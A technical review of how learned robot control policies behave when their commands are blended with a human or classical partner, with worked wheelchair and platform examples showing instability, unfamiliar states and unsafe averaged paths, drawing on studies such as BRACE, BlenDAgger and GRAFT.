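# Robustness of Learned Control Policies When Control Is Shared or Blended

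## What is blended control, and what can change in it?

In blended control, two controllers steer one machine at once. Each computes a command, and the machine executes a mixture of the two commands. Often one controller is a person and the other a computer, as in assisted wheelchairs and remotely operated robot arms, but both can be programs. Blended control was in use before machine learning was applied to it. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) include Goertz's 1963 proposal among the first examples. It described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise input. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) date the term "shared control" to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s.

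The newer element is a controller that has learned its behaviour from data or by trial and error. It is trained under one mixture of control on one machine, and may then have to work under a different mixture or on a different machine. Robustness here is how well it still controls the machine after such a change.

### From the joystick to the wheels

*Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* (Xi and Shino, 2020) describes a shared-control wheelchair designed for people with severe physical impairments. The user's joystick input gives a forward speed and a turning rate, while a planning program computes its own pair using a standard method for steering around obstacles. The chair takes a weighted average of the two forward speeds and, with a separate weight, of the two turning rates. The resulting forward speed equals r(ω_R + ω_L)/2 and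 the resulting turning rate equals r(ω_R − ω_L)/W, where r is the radius of the rear wheels, W is the distance between them, and ω_R and ω_L are the rotation speeds of the right and left rear wheels.

Suppose the user commands the chair to move straight ahead at 0.6 metres per second, while the planner, because there is a wall ahead, commands 0.2 metres per second and a left turn of 0.5 radians per second. With equal weights, the chair moves at 0.4 metres per second and turns left at 0.25 radians per second. If the wheels are half a metre apart, the right one rolls at about 0.46 metres per second and the left one at about 0.34. Neither the user nor the planner commanded this motion, but both observe where it takes the chair and then issue new commands.

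Xi and Shino's planner is a conventional program, and their learning algorithm sets the weights. If a trained network replaced the planner, the chair would have a learned policy in its command path. A policy is a rule that maps observations, such as position, speed or a camera image, to commands. A learned policy gets its rule from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error scored by a numerical reward, or from imitating recorded demonstrations. Its partner controller is whatever shares the command with it, which can be a person, a classical control law, another policy or a safety filter.

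The machine and its controllers form a closed loop, because each command affects the next observation. The loop is stable if it returns towards the intended state after a small disturbance. For example, a wheelchair knocked a few centimetres off its line moves back to it instead of weaving more and more widely. The loop is safe if it never enters a set of forbidden states, such as contact with a wall. A stable loop can still be unsafe, for example if the wheelchair's intended line runs into a door frame.

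Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those in which it is used. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no partner involved. The researchers had π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot-arm motions, put a packet of cream cheese into a basket. They then moved the packet away from its position in the training data, in eight layouts. The object and the instruction stayed the same, but the success rate fell steeply as they moved the packet farther.

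With those terms in place, the mixture itself is one line:

u = w·u_learned + (1 − w)·u_partner

Here u is the command that reaches the machine and w is the weight given to the learned policy, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The formula only makes sense for commands that can be averaged, such as speeds. A gripper command is either open or closed, so Zhou and colleagues blend only the six numbers that describe the arm's motion and handle the gripper with a separate rule that lets the person's choice temporarily override the model's.

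### Ways to share a command

The best-studied arrangement is assisted teleoperation, in which a person (the pilot) drives a robot, often from a distance, with help from a program (called the copilot when it is a learned policy). Dragan and Srinivasa formulated this as policy blending, and much later work uses their formulation. The robot executes (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the pilot's input and P is the robot's prediction of where the pilot would like it to go next.

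This splits assistance into two problems, prediction and arbitration. Prediction means guessing the goal from the pilot's movements so far. For example, if the path already taken would be an inefficient way to reach the left-hand cup, that cup is probably not the goal. Arbitration means choosing α, which may vary from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on confidence in the prediction. One measure of confidence they offer is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Arbitration is timid if it keeps α small even at high confidence, and aggressive if it makes α large even at low confidence.

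Much earlier work fits this form. A force field that pushes a robot away from obstacles amounts to a second policy, blended in at a constant α. A "virtual fixture", which guides the pilot along a set path, blends the raw input with its projection onto the path. The follow-up paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), drew on a user study to argue that arbitration should depend on context, on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. If that is right, a copilot's weight in the blend will probably change with these factors.

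*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes linear blending as widely adopted for assistive wheelchairs and as a de facto standard beyond them. But it is far from universal. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues classified, 32 used input blending, 18 used filtering and 12 used traded control, where human and machine take turns.

The partner can also be a classical controller, which an engineer derives from a model of the machine. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) mixes such a controller with a policy while the policy is still learning. The executed command is u_learned/(1 + λ) + λ·u_prior/(1 + λ), where u_prior is the classical command and λ is its weight relative to the learned command, so w = 1/(1 + λ).

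The purpose is to make reinforcement learning more consistent, because its results vary a great deal from one training run to the next. In terms of w, they prove that mixing multiplies that variance by w², while the final policy's distance from the optimum can be as much as (1 − w) times the classical controller's distance. A small w therefore makes training consistent but may produce a mediocre policy. They also let λ rise wherever the policy's value predictions are poor, so here too the weight can change from one state to the next.

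A residual policy adds a correction to a base controller's command instead of averaging with it. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) built a powered wheelchair with this structure, though its correction comes from a simple path-following law rather than a learned policy. A person walks behind the wheelchair and pushes it by two handles with force sensors. The person alone sets the forward speed, while the automation adds its correction to the person's turning rate. In one mode, the correction is scaled by a factor that falls from 1 at the start of the path to 0 halfway and rises back to 1 at the end. This gives the person the most freedom in the middle of the path, where precision matters least.

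The blending formula covers this case. If b is the base command and c is the full correction, then b + w·c equals (1 − w)·b + w·(b + c), which blends the base command with the fully corrected one.

A safety filter passes acceptable commands and alters or replaces the others. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier systems that check whether the user's command leads to an unsafe state and substitute another if it does. The learned policy can either act as the filter or issue the commands being filtered. When it issues the commands, w stays at 1 most of the time and drops only near danger.

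In a takeover, one controller has full control. HG-DAgger, a method for improving robot policies through human corrections, uses takeovers, setting w to 0 while the person intervenes and to 1 otherwise. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced this switch with a blend. It lowers w when the person's command points away from the policy's, when the policy is in an unfamiliar state, or when the person pushes hard. It computes w separately for horizontal motion, vertical motion and rotation, so a person can correct the height of a gripper and leave its orientation to the policy.

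Some systems share control without any weight on commands. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) feeds the user's input to the learned policy as one more observation, and the policy alone selects the action. The smart wheelchair in *CoNav Chair* (2025) has a number between 0 and 1 for the user's influence, but that number is part of the cost function that a planner tries to minimize when it searches for a motion. Setting it to 0.5 need not produce the average of two commands, so it is not equivalent to w.

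### Averaging two commands and choosing one

Averaging two controllers' actions and choosing between the controllers can produce quite different behavior, even with the same weight. If there is an obstacle straight ahead and one controller steers left around it while the other steers right, an equal average drives into it, but following either controller throughout avoids it. Oh and colleagues note more generally that a blended action may be worse than following either policy.

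Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define both versions mathematically, with an adversary as the partner. In one version, the machine executes the weighted average (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's command and ā the adversary's. In the other, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability α at each step. They liken the average to a constant interfering force and the random replacement to a sudden push. Some deterministic policy is always optimal under random replacement, but the best policy under averaging may have to randomise, since an adversary that can predict a command can offset it.

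Zhou and colleagues compared averaging the two commands with choosing between them, using 14 participants and two simulated tasks. Whenever the person touched the controls, w went to 0 (takeover), to 0.5 (equal blend), or to a value that depended on the angle between the two commands: nearly 1 when they agreed, 0.5 at right angles, and nearly 0 when they were opposed. The equal blend succeeded 44.0% of the time, the same rate as unassisted teleoperation. Takeover succeeded 65.5% of the time and the angle-based weight 75.0%.

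The equal blend didn't reduce the reported workload either. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because one task required sustained motion directly against the model's own. Equal and opposite commands cancel at w = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa had proved that blending can trap a robot permanently only if the prediction opposes every possible input with exactly the cancelling weight (or if the robot has full control and stands still). They could fairly call that case adversarial, but partial, temporary cancellation can evidently occur without an adversary. On a real arm, with 13 participants and two other tasks, the equal blend did much better, at 64.3%, compared with 77.4% for takeover, 67.2% for the angle-based weight and 34.5% for teleoperation alone. Two tasks per setting are too few to rank the rules, but enough to show that the ranking depends on the task.

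### One symbol for the weight

Papers differ in whose share of control their symbol represents. The table converts the main conventions to w. It includes *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), in which a mobile robot averages joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program, giving each a constant weight of 0.5.

| Source | Symbol, and what it measures | w |
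|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | α, share of the robot's prediction | α |
| Zhou and colleagues | α, share of the pretrained model | α |
| Smith and colleagues (BlenDAgger) | α, share of the policy, per group of axes | α |
| Cheng and colleagues | λ, pull of the classical controller | 1/(1 + λ) |
| Tessler and colleagues | α, share of the adversary | 1 − α |
| Xi and Shino | k, share of the user | 1 − k |
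| *VFH+ based shared control* | α, share of the operator | 1 − α |

In the last two rows, the machine runs a classical program, so w is the machine's share rather than a learned policy's. In the random-replacement version of Tessler and colleagues' problem, 1 − α is the probability that the policy's command is executed unchanged.

### The partner as part of the environment

Write f for the machine's response, so that its next state is f(x, u) when it is in state x and receives command u. Write π for the learned policy and κ for the partner. Under blending, the next state is

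f(x, w·π(x) + (1 − w)·κ(x))

The policy determines only π(x). Everything else in that expression, including w and κ, is part of the policy's environment. Training fits π to that environment, and a new weight or a new partner changes the environment even if the machine stays the same.

Tessler and colleagues prove a version of this: guarding against an adversary that takes over with probability α is the same problem as guarding against the worst case in a certain set of machine dynamics. Conversely, they remark, a robot heavier than expected behaves as if an adversary were pushing against it. Cardeñoso Fernandez and Caarls (2021) give a practical example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Haptic Shared Control in Unknown Tasks*. They trained a custom policy for each user, which applies guiding forces to the device in the pilot's hand and learns from how the hand moves in response.

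### What can change after training

The weight, w, is the most obvious thing that can change. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot that replays a demonstrated path while a scripted operator pushes it away from an obstacle whenever it comes too close. He tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and looked for the largest that still avoided collision. That weight was 0.1 for one new obstacle position and 0.6 for another. A designer may therefore have to retune w when an obstacle moves, and each command from a policy trained at the old weight then has a larger or smaller effect than before.

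The partner can change when a different person uses the chair, and Xi and Shino found that the type of user deeply affected the results of their shared control. The same person's behavior can also change. They note that for people with very weak physical functions, the surrounding temperature or the position in which they hold the input device can alter how they operate the chair.

The operating condition can also change. It includes anything besides the blending weight that alters the machine's response. For a vehicle, Tessler and colleagues list traction, tyre pressure, humidity, mass and the state of the road. Delay is also part of the operating condition, and so are the surroundings if the policy depends on them as heavily as π0.5 did on the position of the cream cheese.

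The speed of a change matters separately from its size. Tyres lose pressure over weeks, which leaves time to notice. In Zhou and colleagues' takeover mode, w drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the person's input passes a tiny threshold. The drop happens within one control step, which is a twentieth of a second in their simulations. Smith and colleagues smooth the weight so that the person can react to it. Each step closes half the remaining gap to the target, so about seven eighths of a change is complete after three steps.

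These changes rarely happen one at a time. When a BlenDAgger user pushes harder, the partner's command grows and the weight on the policy falls. The weight then depends on what both controllers are doing, so it is part of the closed loop rather than a setting fixed from outside.

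## Why does a policy trained at one weight fail at another?

A machine with a single quantity to control is enough to show the problem. Let x be a wheelchair's distance from its intended line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Without any command the wheelchair drifts, and each step multiplies the distance by 1.2. A command u adds to that, so the next distance is

x' = 1.2x + u

The partner controller commands −0.4x. The learned policy commands −kx, where the gain k is the one number that training adjusts. Putting the blend of the two commands into the equation gives x' = mx, with

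m = 0.8 + w(0.4 − k)

Each step multiplies the error by m, so the error shrinks toward zero if m is between −1 and 1 and grows if m is outside that range. If m is negative, the wheelchair also crosses the line at every step. With the partner alone (w = 0), m is 0.8, so the partner can stabilize the wheelchair but removes only a fifth of the error per step.

Suppose the policy is trained at w = 0.25 and rewarded for staying close to the line. The best gain is k = 3.6, which makes m zero. If the wheelchair is 10 centimetres off the line, the policy commands −36 and the partner −4. The blend is 0.25 × (−36) + 0.75 × (−4) = −12, which cancels the 12 centimetres that drift would have produced.

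With this gain, m = 0.8 − 3.2w. At w = 0.5, the wheelchair overshoots but settles. An error of 10 centimetres becomes 8 on the other side, then 6.4 on the original side, and keeps shrinking. Above w = 0.5625, m is below −1 and each overshoot is larger than the last. At w = 1, where the policy controls the wheelchair alone, the error switches sides and grows 2.4-fold at each step, from 10 centimetres to 24, then 58, then 138.

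Nothing in training discouraged this gain, because the policy never had to control the machine by itself. More generally, the best gain for a training weight w₀ gives m = 0.8(1 − w/w₀). Stability depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and the loop becomes unstable once w exceeds 2.25w₀, so a policy trained alone (w₀ = 1, k = 1.2) is stable at every weight. Gains between 1.2 and 3.6 keep the loop stable at more weights than 3.6 does, but they correct errors more slowly during training.

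Lowering the weight is harmless here only because the partner can stabilise the machine alone. If the partner commanded −0.1x, m would be 1.1 at w = 0, so the error would grow without the policy. The example is also favourable because it is one-dimensional. In one dimension, blending two controllers that each stabilise the machine alone always gives a stable loop, but this isn't true in general.

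The policy failed here because it had learned to compensate for a small share of control by commanding too much, since the blend would dilute its commands. Two other mechanisms can make a policy depend on its weight. A new weight can take the machine into unfamiliar states, where the policy's output is unreliable. Two parts of a controller can also divide the labour, learning to do together what neither can do alone.

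### Compensation for a small share

If compensation were the only problem, multiplying the policy's departure from the partner's command by 0.25/w would correct it, restoring m = 0 at every weight. At w = 1, for example, the effective gain becomes 0.4 + 0.25 × 3.2 = 1.2, the gain the policy would have learned alone. The correction requires knowing both the current weight and the partner's command.

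People may compensate too. In an experiment with BlenDAgger by Smith and colleagues, the policy's weight averaged 0.50 while expert demonstrators made corrections, so the experts' own commands had about half the influence. The researchers then trained policies for full autonomy on either the blended commands that the robot had executed or the human part alone. On a simulated coffee-making task, the policies trained on blended commands succeeded 8%, 15% and 27% of the time over three rounds, while those trained on the human commands succeeded 0%, 5% and 23% of the time.

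This would be expected if people push harder, or aim differently, when they have only half the control. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Raw human commands may simply be rougher than blended ones, and the final gap of four percentage points is no larger than the variation between training runs.

A policy can also end up with less influence than it had in training. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) simulates robot arms whose motors weaken as they heat up, draw too much current or lose voltage. It multiplies the policy's motion commands by a capacity factor between 0 and 1. For example, multiplying a command by 0.3 is the same as blending it at w = 0.3 with a partner that always commands zero.

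Unchanged policies completed their tasks less often when the motors were under severe heat or current stress. ACT, an imitation-learned policy with about 52 million parameters, lifted an object in 100% of trials on healthy motors, 99% under moderate heat, 57% under severe heat and 27% under severe current stress. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, fell from 100% to 10% under severe current stress. On a harder task called Square, the same stress cut ACT's success rate from 67% to 1%.

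The simulation also adds noise or ripple to the commands, so lost influence can't be the only cause of the failures. Still, the pattern fits the one-dimensional example, where a reduced weight slows correction without making the loop unstable. Slow correction may be good enough for lifting an object but useless for a task with tight tolerances.

Sagar and Senanayake add compensation deliberately, by training an adapter to divide each command by the estimated capacity. The divisor has a floor of 0.05, so the adapter can amplify a command up to twentyfold before it hits its limits. On healthy motors, such amplification would be as harmful as the gain of 3.6 is at w = 1. The adapter therefore passes commands through unchanged whenever temperature, current and voltage are all normal.

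### Unfamiliar states

Well before the loop becomes unstable, a new weight changes where the machine spends its time. Bumps, gusts and sensor errors disturb real machines at every step. Add a random disturbance with standard deviation σ to the wheelchair's equation, and its distance from the line settles into a spread s that reproduces itself from one step to the next. This requires s² = m²s² + σ², which gives

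s = σ/√(1 − m²)

At the training weight, m is zero and the spread is σ. The spread is 1.67σ at w = 0.5 and about 3.6σ at w = 0.55, although the loop is still stable at both weights.

If the policy commanded exactly −3.6x everywhere, this would only cause larger fluctuations in x. But a neural network approximates that rule where it had data, and training doesn't constrain its output elsewhere. Suppose its command is off by at most δ. Each step then adds at most wδ to the distance, and each later step multiplies that addition by m, so the accumulated offset can't exceed wδ/(1 − |m|). The table shows both effects for the policy with k = 3.6, with the fourth column assuming normally distributed disturbances.

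| w | m | Spread relative to training | Time spent beyond three training standard deviations | Largest offset from a command error of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.67 | 7% | 0 |
| 0.25 (training) | 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.25δ |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.67 | 7% | 2.5δ |
| 0.55 | −0.96 | 3.57 | 40% | 13.75δ |
| 0.5625 and above | −1 or below | grows without limit | – | grows without limit |

At w = 0.55 the wheelchair spends two fifths of its time in states it almost never visited in training. The same command error can also do 55 times as much damage as at the training weight. So the network probably makes larger errors at w = 0.55, where the loop is less able to tolerate them.

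The slope of the network's output also matters. At w = 0.25 the loop tolerates any gain up to 7.6, but at w = 0.55 the limit is 3.67, so a network whose output steepens by little more than 2% outside its data would make large errors grow. If the output instead levels off beyond three training standard deviations, even at w = 1 the wheelchair swings from side to side by several times the training spread rather than diverging.

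*Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) similarly treats the learning error as a disturbance that depends on feedback, and concludes that the error must be small at every output the closed loop can visit, not just at the training samples. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes control problems in which an imitating policy's error along its own path is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data.

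The states a policy encounters can differ from those in its training data even when the weight stays the same. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, argues that a network trained offline alters the distribution of states as soon as it enters the control loop. In the paper's simulations of a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear vibrating system, networks that stayed fixed after training failed to prevent divergence from the intended path. Changing the weight adds another shift in the distribution.

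Smith and colleagues measured how the way a human and a policy share control affects which states a robot visits. They counted a state as unfamiliar if its distance from the training data exceeded 99% of the training distances. With novice users, the robot entered fewer unfamiliar states when it blended the human's and the policy's commands than when the human took over completely. With experts, the comparison was inconclusive. Because the robots and tasks were the same, the novices' result suggests that the sharing rule alone can change how often a robot enters unfamiliar states.

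### Division of labour

In the wheelchair example the partner was fixed. Suppose instead that two parts learn together, a base that commands −bx and a residual policy that adds −cx. Then m = 1.2 − b − c, and every pair with b + c = 1.2 performs perfectly, so training on performance alone gives no basis for choosing among these pairs.

The pairs behave very differently once the residual is removed. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the base alone gives m = 0.2 and works well. With b = −1.2 and c = 2.4, the base pushes the wrong way and the residual more than offsets it. The two together control the machine perfectly, but neither can stabilize it alone, since the base gives m = 2.4 and the residual gives m = −1.2.

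Something like this seems to have happened in a drone controller. In *BRACE*, Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) trained a small quadcopter to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, in wind whose strength and direction it has to infer. The quadcopter compares its predicted motion with its actual motion, and two filters, one for slow changes and one for fast ones, turn the difference into an estimate of the disturbance. A nominal network proposes a horizontal velocity without using the estimate, and a smaller residual network adds a correction that depends on it.

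The sum becomes a velocity target twice a second, and a classical controller tracks that target at 40 steps per second. The residual therefore changes the drone's velocity target, while the classical controller handles the low-level flying.

Choi and colleagues simulated three environments:

- Corridor has two zones, in which the wind pushes one way or the other along a single axis.
- Quadrant has four zones, each with wind from any horizontal direction.
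- Urban uses a wind field derived from measurements in a city.

In Corridor and Quadrant, the wind's force was between 0.1 and 0.5 times the drone's weight and varied by up to a further 10% at each control step. The drone could cross from one wind into another without warning. It trained for 500 rounds in still air, then 4,500 in wind.

The full system reached the goal safely in 59.4% of Quadrant trials and 65.6% of Corridor trials. The researchers then set the residual to zero, which in this report's notation changes its weight from 1 to 0, and left everything else in place. Success fell to 15.9% in Quadrant and 0.0% in Corridor.

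Some loss was inevitable because the nominal network receives no information about the wind. Choi and colleagues also trained a separate policy from the start without the wind estimate, and it succeeded in 45.1% of the Quadrant trials and 51.2% of the Corridor trials. This suggests that going without the estimate lowered success by about 14 percentage points in each environment. The nominal network's success rate was a further 29 points lower in Quadrant and 51 points lower in Corridor because it had trained alongside a residual.

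The residual's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In strong wind it pushes against the wind, as it should, but when the estimated wind is weak it reinforces the nominal network's movement towards the goal. The residual had evidently taken over part of the ordinary navigation, which has little to do with wind.

This happened despite a training rule meant to keep the two roles apart. The rule assigns credit by comparing how likely the chosen velocity would have been with and without the residual. If the two likelihoods are about equal, the nominal network gets most of the credit; otherwise the residual does. After the early training in still air, the residual's share of the credit settled near 0.75. Without the rule, the success rate in Quadrant peaked near 50% and then declined, while the residual kept growing.

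How the work is split between the nominal network and the residual also depends on chance. The figures of 15.9% and 0.0% come from the training run that did best in validation. Over five runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the nominal network's success ranged from 14.7% to 43.2% in Quadrant and from 0.0% to 16.7% in Corridor. The corresponding ranges for the full system were much narrower, at 57.8–60.9% and 57.4–64.0%. Runs with similar success rates with the residual could differ greatly without it, much as the wheelchair's b and c can vary while their sum stays the same.

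The low-level controller was still working in all of these trials, so a trial may have failed because the drone collided with something or did not reach its goal in time, rather than because it became unstable in the air.

### Would a frozen base behave differently?

BRACE trains its residual and nominal networks jointly, whereas the usual practice is to train the base, freeze it, and then train the residual. Freezing the base fixes b in the wheelchair equation, so a base frozen at b = 0.4 gives m = 0.8 when the residual disappears, whatever the residual has learned.

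Choi and colleagues also trained a version in which they trained the nominal network for 3,000 rounds, then froze it and trained the residual for 2,000. The lower bounds on its success rate were 50.1–53.8% in Quadrant and 53.5–62.1% in Corridor, a few points lower than with joint training. They do not report how this version performs without its residual, which would have been the most direct test of whether joint training caused the collapse.

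The closest available evidence comes from walking robots. *GRAFT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with SONIC, a controller pretrained mainly on flat ground to make a humanoid robot follow recorded human movements. It froze SONIC and trained a residual that corrects the leg commands for stairs, gaps and platforms. With the residual off, the robot executes SONIC's commands unchanged. Training also penalized corrections on flat ground, which leaves the residual little opportunity to take over ordinary walking.

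When Li and colleagues switched the residual off during a simulated walk on flat ground, the robot kept walking, and switching it back on caused no jolt. On difficult terrain, SONIC succeeded in 39 of 40 trials with the residual and 3 of 40 without it. This drop is steeper than BRACE's in Quadrant, but SONIC alone could never climb those stairs, whereas BRACE's nominal network lost performance that a policy with the same information can achieve.

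Freezing the base makes the effect of removing the residual predictable, because someone can test the remaining controller beforehand. How well that controller performs depends on the task. In *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), the frozen base for a robot hand succeeded 52.2% of the time alone and 74.7% with its residual. On a real Unitree G1 robot, SONIC alone stepped in place in front of a platform that the combined system crossed. That failure is fairly harmless, but losing the residual halfway up a staircase could be much worse, and Li and colleagues switched it off only on flat ground.

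The on–off tests provide little evidence about partial weights, because half of a good correction may not give half the benefit. For example, a foot that rises only half as high as a step requires will probably hit the step.

Another way to limit dependence is to use the residual only where the base needs help. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) lets the base act alone wherever the base's estimated uncertainty is below a threshold. With a constant threshold, the combined policy did not improve far beyond its base. It performed best when the threshold fell to zero during training. That leaves the residual free to improve on the base everywhere, so the system stands to lose more without it.

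### Why a small correction is hard to learn

Designers can cap that loss by keeping the residual small. A common form of the executed command is

a = a_base + λ·a_res

where a_base comes from the frozen base, a_res from the residual policy, and λ is a small number such as 0.1. If a_res can't exceed 1 in size, removing the residual changes the command by at most 0.1. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, studied why such residuals learn so slowly.

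Ma and colleagues' explanation centres on the critic, a network that predicts future reward from the current state and command. The residual policy improves by following the critic's gradient, changing its output in the direction that raises the predicted reward. But the critic receives the sum a, in which the base command is much larger than the correction. They call this a structural scale mismatch.

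Part of the difficulty is that, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a_res is λ times the gradient with respect to a. At λ = 0.1, the residual policy gets a tenth of the signal it would get if it controlled the whole command. The same scaling applies in ordinary blending, so a policy trained at w = 0.25 gets a quarter of the signal. A small share therefore makes learning harder and, as with the wheelchair, favours large outputs.

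The critic may also be insensitive to small differences in its input. Ma and colleagues applied layer normalization to the critic, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range. On a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, this roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the residual. Although the residual barely changed the distribution of commands, the normalized critic predicted clearly different rewards with and without it. Normalizing the residual policy's network did not help, which supports their view that the problem is in value prediction.

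They also identified a cold-start problem. At first, the critic has not yet learned how well the base policy performs, so its early errors can steer the residual the wrong way. Training on the peg task failed entirely without data from the base policy acting alone, but succeeded with 20,000 recorded steps of it. With both remedies, the system reached 90% success on that task about six times faster than an earlier residual method.

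Training with a small residual weight λ does not protect a policy if λ is later increased. A policy trained at λ = 0.1 may have learned to output its largest corrections routinely, because each one moved the machine so little. If a designer raises λ to 0.3 to give the residual more authority, those corrections triple, and the policy has the same problem as the wheelchair controller with a gain of 3.6.

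## Can two controllers that are each safe be unsafe together?

Two controllers that are each safe can be unsafe together, even with only one obstacle. Suppose a wheelchair is following a straight path, and an obstacle on the path extends 1 metre to either side (counting half the wheelchair's width). The learned policy steers for a line 1.5 metres to the left of the path, and the partner controller for a line 1.5 metres to the right. Either controller alone clears the obstacle by half a metre.

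Let x be the wheelchair's distance to the left of the path. Each controller commands a sideways speed proportional to the distance from its own line, so the policy commands −g(x − 1.5) and the partner commands −g(x + 1.5), with the same gain g. Their blend is

u = −g(x − (3w − 1.5))

The wheelchair therefore settles on a line 3w − 1.5 metres to the left of the path, which runs through the obstacle for every w between 1/6 and 5/6. It hits the middle of the obstacle at w = 0.5, and a point 0.6 metres to the left of the path at w = 0.7.

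This loop is stable, but it settles on a line that neither controller would settle on alone. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists such unintended resting points among the reasons blended controllers are hard to certify.

The problem comes from the shape of the safe region. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. An empty corridor is convex, so the average of two positions inside it is also inside it. An obstacle in the corridor can split the safe region in two, and the average of a position on one side and a position on the other can then fall inside the obstacle.

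A collision happens only if the disagreement lasts. If both controllers steered toward whichever side was nearer, they would steer the same way as soon as the wheelchair drifted a little to one side. But a person may keep steering right because the destination is there, while a program that has no information about the destination keeps steering left.

### What averaging assumes

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Pete Trautman worked out when averaging is optimal. He uses one probability distribution for the paths the person may want and another for the paths the robot rates as safe and efficient. A third term favors agreement by falling off with the squared distance between the two paths. The rate depends on a constant γ, and a smaller γ ties the robot more closely to the person. The shared command follows the most probable combination of paths.

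Linear blending comes out of this exactly if the robot takes the person's input literally, with no uncertainty, and if the robot's own options form a single bell curve. With σ² as the variance of that curve, the weight is

w = γ/(γ + σ²)

So the robot gets more of the command when its plan is precise, or when it doesn't have to follow the person closely.

A single bell curve describes the robot's safe options badly at the obstacle, because they have two peaks, one on each side, with almost nothing between them. Suppose the robot scores the left at 0.6 and the right at 0.4, and the person heads right. Blending averages the person's path with the robot's higher-scoring path on the left, and at middling weights the blended path hits the obstacle. A much higher robot weight w would override the person's safe choice, and a much lower one would leave the person without help.

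Trautman's alternative keeps both options and multiplies each one's score by exp(−d²/2s), where d is the option's distance from the person's path and s combines γ with the variance of that option's peak. If s is 1 square metre, the score of the left option, which is 3 metres away, drops from 0.6 to less than 0.007. The right option's score stays at 0.4, so the robot goes right, as the person does.

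He also gives a theorem that linear blending is suboptimal whenever either distribution has more than one peak. That is a bit too strong because, as he concedes, blending is still optimal if the person's path and the robot's preferred path lie close together. "Optimal" also means optimal under his own probability model, although the geometry of the obstacle doesn't depend on that model. He ran no experiments.

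A robot that first predicts the person's goal, as Dragan and Srinivasa proposed, will run into this conflict less often. Trautman objects that such a robot counts the person's input twice, once in the prediction and once in the average. This double counting seems to me a better reason to distrust the nominal weight than to expect collisions.

Knowing the goal also doesn't determine which way to go around an obstacle, since routes to the same cup can pass a vase on either side.

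### Two stable controllers, one unstable blend

Blending can also make a machine unstable with no obstacle in sight. This can't happen to a machine with a single quantity to control, but two quantities are enough. Take a platform that one motor moves east–west and another moves north–south, and let a and b be its position errors in the two directions. Without commands it stays where it is. Under the learned policy alone, the next errors are

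a' = 0.5a + 2b, b' = 0.5b

and under the partner alone they are

a' = 0.5a, b' = 2a + 0.5b

Suppose the policy has control and the platform starts 10 centimetres off in b only. The error in b halves at every step, but it also adds to the error in a, which is 20, 20, 15, 10 and 6.25 centimetres over the next five steps. Both errors eventually vanish. When the partner has control, the same happens with a and b swapped.

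As matrices, the two loops are [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which it multiplies some particular pattern of errors at each step, and a loop is stable if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. Here both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. The blend of the two is [[0.5, 2w], [2(1 − w), 0.5]], and its eigenvalues are

0.5 ± 2√(w(1 − w))

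The larger eigenvalue exceeds 1 for every w between about 0.067 and 0.933. At w = 0.5 it is 1.5, so errors of 10 centimetres in both directions grow to 15 after one step and 22.5 after two. They grow because the blend lets the error in each direction add to the error in the other, whereas under either controller alone this happens in one direction only and the errors die out.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*. The machine follows x' = Ax + Bu, where x now lists n quantities. The partner commands −K₁x and the policy commands −K₂x. Theorem 1 of the paper requires n to be at least 2 and B to be square and of full rank, so there are as many independent inputs as quantities to control. Then, for any weight strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any K₁, there is a K₂ that stabilises the machine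 on its own but makes the blend unstable.

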